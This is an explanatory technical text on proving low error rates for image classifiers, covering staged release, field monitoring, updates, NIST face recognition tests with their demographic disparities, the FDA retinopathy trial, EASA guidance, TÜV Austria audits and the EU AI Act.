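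Comparing a classifier's error rates on simulated and real images has almost no value when failures are very rare. A classifier with an error rate of 10^-5 or 10^-8 would probably make no errors on 500 real images. A simulator that left out every difficult condition would also show no errors, so the two estimates would match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in the simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development, but they leave the method for combining such evidence to future work. Even when the rates match, the simulated failures may be entirely different from the real ones.

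Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a low error rate in the simulator, but it does not make the simulator more realistic.

### Releasing a classifier in stages

If testing before release can't prove that the error rate is below the required limit, an operator can release the classifier on a small scale and expand its use as evidence accumulates. Risk stays low at first because few people are exposed. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation in one stage supports a prediction about the next.

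The formula for a clean record implies that a staged release would have to grow slowly. After a million images without an error, an assessor with no other knowledge can be 95% sure only that the next 53,000 or so will also be free of errors. The chance of getting from one million to 300 million without an error is 1 in 300. A staged release therefore moves the long test into use, where an error can do harm, so the early stages need a person or another safeguard to catch mistakes.

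### Checking images from the field

Once the classifier is in use, the operator can label a random sample of its images. At the factory, staff already recheck rejected parts, so the sample should come from parts the classifier called "sound". Suppose a worn lamp raises the miss rate from 0.2% to 2%, or 100 missed scratches a year. One in 10,000 "sound" parts is then scratched. If staff inspect 1,000 of them a week, they will take ten weeks on average to find the first missed scratch, and about 20 scratched parts will have passed by then.

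The factory can detect a problem faster by sending 50 parts with known scratches down the line every week. An inspector with a miss rate of 2% will miss an average of one a week, compared with one every ten weeks at 0.2%. The factory can use these parts to detect the effects of a worn lamp or a dirty lens, but not failures on new kinds of scratch, so it needs the random sample too.

Labelling field data is harder when the classifier's output changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes a car brake. The absence of an accident afterwards doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually by simulation. They recommend logging each decision with the software version, the input and the conditions, so that this reconstruction can be done later.

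### Alarms that work without labels

Software can check for *distribution shift*, a difference between the images tested and those seen in use, without anyone labelling images. It might compare the average brightness, the network's internal features or its confidence scores with their values during the test. The factory can also count rejected parts. An inspector within its limits rejects about 115 parts a week, give or take about 11 by chance.

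If the inspector started missing half of all scratches, weekly rejections would fall to about 67, and everyone would notice. But if its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2%, it would miss ten times as many scratches as before, while rejections would fall by fewer than two a week, too small a change to notice amid the normal variation.

Other harmful changes don't show up in the averages either. A new tool might cause 100 scratches a year of a kind that the network has never seen, but 100 images in a million barely affect any statistic. The correct label can also change while the images stay the same, for instance if a customer starts to count fine polishing marks as scratches. A new lamp, however, may set off every alarm without causing any errors. An alarm is a reason to label more images, but the error rate can also change without setting one off.

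### When the mix of images changes

Some changes in the conditions of use can be measured without labels, such as the share of red parts. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to update the error bound after such a change. If a test covered several groups without a failure, the new bound is approximately

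ln(1/α) × the largest value of (share in use / number of tests), taken over all groups.

If the classifier misses none of 1,500 random scratched parts, about 300 of them red, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.2%. If red parts later make up 60% of scratched parts instead of 20%, the bound rises to 0.6%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

Groups that are rare in testing pose the greatest risk if they become more common in use. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only six of those tests cover a group that makes up 0.2% of use. If that group's share rises to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Testing the group 300 more times beforehand would have kept the bound to 0.22%. The factory can likewise test more parts in a colour that it expects to sell more often.

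An operator may also have good reason to think that the new conditions are easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drove safely in winter and now drives in summer. An assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and wants to show that at most one situation in 1,000 leads to a failure. For her, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 summer situations, the winter record raises her confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off because more winter driving can't remove her doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

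### What remains after an update

The proven bound applies only to the classifier as it was before retraining. In their 2020 study of cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from the old version an assessor can still use if she believes the update made nothing worse. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to prove the bound for the company that started with a belief of 90%.

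| Belief that the new version is at least as safe | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a belief of 80%, the company would need more miles than it needed for the old version, because the calculation carries over the old record but not the original 90% belief that the car met its goal. If the company can justify that belief separately for the new version, it is better off starting again and driving 69 million miles.

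A longer record for the old version can even make matters worse. If the old version has driven far enough, the assessor becomes almost certain that it is extremely safe. The new version is then unlikely to be safer, so the cautious calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the update made the system less safe.

For classifiers, a belief of 99% is hard to defend, because retraining usually causes some negative flips, which are inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Before using the new version to make any decisions, the factory can replace some of this belief with evidence by inspecting the parts that the two versions classify differently.

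Frequent updates also limit the evidence available about any one version. About 417 scratched parts pass the camera each month. Even if inspectors found all of them by other means and the classifier missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate after a month would be 0.7%. Lowering that bound to 0.2% requires 1,497 scratched parts, which take more than three and a half months to collect, so a factory that retrains the classifier every month cannot establish the lower bound from a single version's record in production.

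## How certifying bodies test image recognition

The factory can decide for itself how to test its scratch inspector, but a company that sells face recognition, medical software or aircraft equipment often has to satisfy an outside body. Four such bodies work very differently: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compares face recognition programs; the FDA; the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); and TÜV Austria.

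| | NIST, face recognition | FDA, an eye disease trial | EASA, aircraft | TÜV Austria, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | Government photo collections | Patients at ten clinics | Data the applicant collects | Random draws from the application domain |
| Developer's access | None | None during the trial | Yes, but not for training | None during development |
| Number | Over a million people in the largest collections | 819 patients | No fixed number | Depends on the limit and confidence level |
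| Fixed in advance | False match rate | Shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly | Limits from the safety assessment | Limits from the risks of the use |
| Result | A published miss rate, with no pass or fail | Permission to sell for a defined use | Approval as part of an aircraft or its equipment | A private certificate |

### Images that developers never see

A face recognition program compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. A *false match* occurs when the program matches photographs of two different people, and a *miss* occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. In *verification*, the program compares one photograph with one other, such as a traveller's photograph with the one in their passport. In *identification*, it searches a whole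 database.

Developers send NIST finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that NIST supplies no training images and forbids programs to adapt to the test photographs. If a program tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers receive a few validation images, but only to check that the software gives the same output at NIST as on their own computers.

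NIST lets each developer submit one program every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their programs to the test data. Nessler and colleagues worry that a fixed test set leaks information. The limit slows this leak but doesn't stop it, because a developer who takes part for ten years can see about 30 detailed sets of results. Old test sets also become too easy. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, said that some of NIST's benchmarks had "saturated" and called for tests at lower false match rates. Biometric Update reported that NIST closed its tests until September 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets.

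### Miss rates in 2026

Programs use different scales for their scores, so NIST sets a separate threshold for each one. It finds the threshold at which the program reaches a chosen false match rate, then reports the miss rate at that threshold. The table gives results from October 2026, as summarised in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a participating company. The median covers all developers with a result in that test.

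| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Police photographs at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
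| Border and self-service kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The lowest miss rate is 24 times as high with kiosk photographs as with visa photographs, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches, so a buyer who plans to install kiosks learns little from the visa result.

NIST chooses the threshold after running the program on the test photographs, whereas the factory had to fix its threshold beforehand. Choosing it afterwards makes the comparison between programs fair, but an operator may not get the same rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* notes that operators often use the threshold their supplier recommends, and that suppliers often base it on internal trials, which may have involved a different mix of people.

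NIST doesn't certify the face recognition programs it tests. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* requires developers who quote their results to add that these "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system". The nearest thing to a pass mark is an accuracy requirement for entering the identification test, but meeting it doesn't approve a program for use in places such as airports. NIST's *FRVT* (2019) already required developers to show high accuracy in verification first, and *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports a new minimum for newcomers.

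### Billions of comparisons, far fewer people

NIST's visa collection covers more than 100,000 people and its border collection more than a million, so there are at least 100 billion ways to pair a visa photograph with a border photograph. Even if the test compares only people of the same sex, tens of billions of pairs remain. Because the same faces appear in many pairs, the comparisons are not independent tests.

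Suppose a tester photographs 1,000 people once each. The photos form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and the program makes no false matches. If the pairs were independent, the upper bound on the false match rate would be about 0.0006% at 95% confidence. But the pairs are not independent, because each face appears in 999 of them. One person whose face resembles many others could cause dozens of false matches, so the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes such people.

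Each pair shares a face with 2(n − 2) other pairs, where n is the number of people. If r is the correlation between the results of two pairs that share a face, the pairs are worth about as much as

[n(n − 1)/2] / [1 + 2(n − 2) × r]

independent ones. This is the same kind of correction as for parts from one paint batch, but here the overlap grows with the size of the sample.

| People | Pairs | Worth, if r = 0.001 | Worth, if r = 0.01 |
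|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 167,000 | 23,800 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 2.4 million | 249,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 250 million | 25 million |

In a large sample, ten times as many people yield a hundred times as many pairs but only about ten times as much information.

Testers can't measure the correlation from a test with no false matches. A cautious tester therefore divides the 1,000 people into 500 pairs that share no faces, which gives a bound of 0.6%, about a thousand times the first bound. To show that the false match rate is at most one in a million this way, a tester needs about six million people. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences was on that scale, with more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people.

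Errors in identity records also matter when false match rates are this low. Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition* that some high similarity scores between supposedly different people come from one person recorded under two identities. If this affected one pair in a million, a program with an actual false match rate of one in a million would appear to have a rate of two in a million.

### One threshold, very different groups

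A threshold that gives a low false match rate overall can give a far higher one for some groups. For the tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the threshold allows three false matches in 100,000 pairs overall, or one in about 33,000. NIST then compares good-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Its slides show these results for one program:

| Group | False match rate |
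|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women up to 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

Face recognition software is about 220 times as likely to confuse two Nigerian women over 65 with each other as it is two young Polish men. In its 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by less than a factor of three. Demographic disparities persist in the latest results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

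The differences grow in importance when a program searches a database, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and there are no false matches between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a wrong person with probability

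1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%,

compared with 0.8% for a man, although there are four times as many men in the database. The formula fails for programs that adjust each score to the rest of the database or skip most of the comparisons, so NIST tests searches separately.

In those tests, one program produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains only a small part of the gap. A large gap isn't inevitable, since another program's false alarm rate for every group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This protects that group, but the stricter threshold causes more misses for everyone.

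### A medical trial with limits set beforehand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect this damage and report a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018).

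The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff there took the photographs after a few hours of training, as they would in normal use. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the developer. Specialists at a separate reading centre determined the correct answers from wider photographs and three-dimensional scans of the retina. These could reveal damage that was hard to see in the system's own images, much as a scanner that measures surface height could reveal scratches that are hard to see in the scratch inspector's images.

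The system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild damage and clear at least 82.5% of the others. Complete results were available for 819 people:

| | Patients | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild damage | 198 | 173 | 87.4% |
| No or mild damage | 621 | 556 | 89.5% |

The researchers had recruited extra patients at high risk. After correcting for this, they reported 87.2% and 90.7%. Both figures are above the limits, but the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't prove that the system detects at least 85% of patients with the disease. If the true detection rate is 87.2%, a trial with an 80% chance of showing that it is at least 85%, at 95% confidence, would need about 1,560 patients with the disease, almost eight times as many as this trial had.

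The system also needed usable photographs, which it obtained for 96.1% of patients. The others still needed a specialist's examination, so a clinic has to count them when estimating how much the system will help. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage, and specified the camera. A clinic with another camera can't rely on the trial's figures.

### Permission to change a medical model

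Retraining would invalidate the trial's result, but a new trial for every update would be slow and expensive. US law allows a compromise called a *predetermined change control plan*. In guidance reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan to make, how they will collect data and retrain the model, and which tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

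This means the FDA judges the procedure for testing later versions as well as the finished model. Like the factory that tests several versions of its inspector, the manufacturer must therefore limit the combined risk of wrongly passing any of the planned updates, and it needs test images that weren't revealed in earlier rounds.

In February 2026, the FDA's quality rules incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires manufacturers to review and verify design changes, and to validate them where appropriate, before introducing them. It doesn't set an error rate for image classifiers, so that still has to come from the plan or the original authorisation.

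### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA extends the strict development process for aviation software to trained models and calls this *learning assurance*. The applicant describes the operating conditions, shows that the data cover them, documents the training, and tests the model on separate data. After converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, the applicant tests it again, because rounding and other changes in the conversion could alter its outputs.

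EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. There are two very different ways to obtain one.

The first starts from the training images. Training selects one network from a huge number of possibilities, so the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. If each of k weights is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^(32k) networks. A standard bound then requires about

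n = (32k × ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2 × ε²)

independent training images to show that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most ε. For just the 61,470 weights and offsets in the last layer of Ropinski and Kranz's network, and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to 6.8 billion images. More refined bounds can be much better, but this simple version is useless for most networks.

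The second way uses test images that had no influence on the model, so the number of weights doesn't matter. Pai's warning system is allowed to miss a "No Entry" sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. To show that it meets this limit, the zero-error formula requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. That is still a large number, but a simulator or a fleet of aircraft might supply it if the approaches represent real use. Neither way is practical for a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

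In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn its guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal, which was open for comment until February 2026, doesn't bind applicants. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal is to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. EASA asks for far more evidence about how a system was developed than NIST does, but it doesn't maintain a hidden set of images for comparing competing systems.

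### What TÜV Austria's auditors find

TÜV Austria's audit comes closest to the procedure the factory followed, but statistical performance is only one of its three parts. The other two cover secure software development, and ethics and data privacy.

Schweighofer and colleagues report that the auditors keep finding the same faults. Developers let information leak from the test data into training, describe the application domain too vaguely, overlook groups for which the system does badly, or have no plan for noticing distribution shift. Any of the first three can leave a developer with a high score and no reason to suspect a problem. An auditor who checked only whether the score was above the limit would pass such a system, so auditors have to spend much of the audit examining where the test data came from.

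TÜV Austria says that its certificate is not an accredited conformity assessment. *Accreditation* means that a national authority has confirmed a certifier's competence for a particular task, and a *conformity assessment* checks whether a product meets legal requirements. The certificate can give a buyer useful evidence, but it can't replace a legally required procedure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

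The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for placing systems on the market to *high-risk* uses, such as searching for people by their faces at a distance. That category excludes software that only confirms that a traveller matches a passport. It also excludes the scratch inspector, unless the inspector's failure could endanger people in a way that product safety law covers.

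Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the people and places the developer intends the system for. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Neither article specifies an error rate, a confidence level or a sample size.

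Under the Act, these rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards. If a developer follows an officially recognized standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The articles don't apply directly to aircraft, but lawmakers must take them into account when writing aviation rules.

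In 2023, Nessler and colleagues criticised the draft of the Act for lacking testable quality requirements. They wanted every conformity assessment to include the steps that the factory followed, from defining a precise application domain to running a statistical test on random samples. Doms, one of the three, works for TÜV Austria, which sells such audits, so he has an interest in the outcome. This doesn't affect the statistical argument.

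There is a good case for leaving the limits to standards for each sector, because a single number in the Act would be too strict for some uses and far too lax for others. The FDA judged the eye disease system useful even though it misses about one in eight patients whose damage is serious enough to flag, but a railway system that overlooked one person in eight would be unacceptable. Experts in a sector also know which errors cause harm, how often a person checks the result and whether a test of the required size is possible.

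But a law can require a sound test without setting the limit itself. The final Act does this in part by requiring, in Article 9, testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a developer must commit to a limit before the test. It doesn't, however, require a random sample or a confidence bound. Suppose a supplier whose product came under the Act set a limit of 0.2% for missed defects, tested 50 defective parts and found every defect. It could report 100% accuracy, although the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.8%, almost 30 times its limit. The standards for each sector would have to prevent this.
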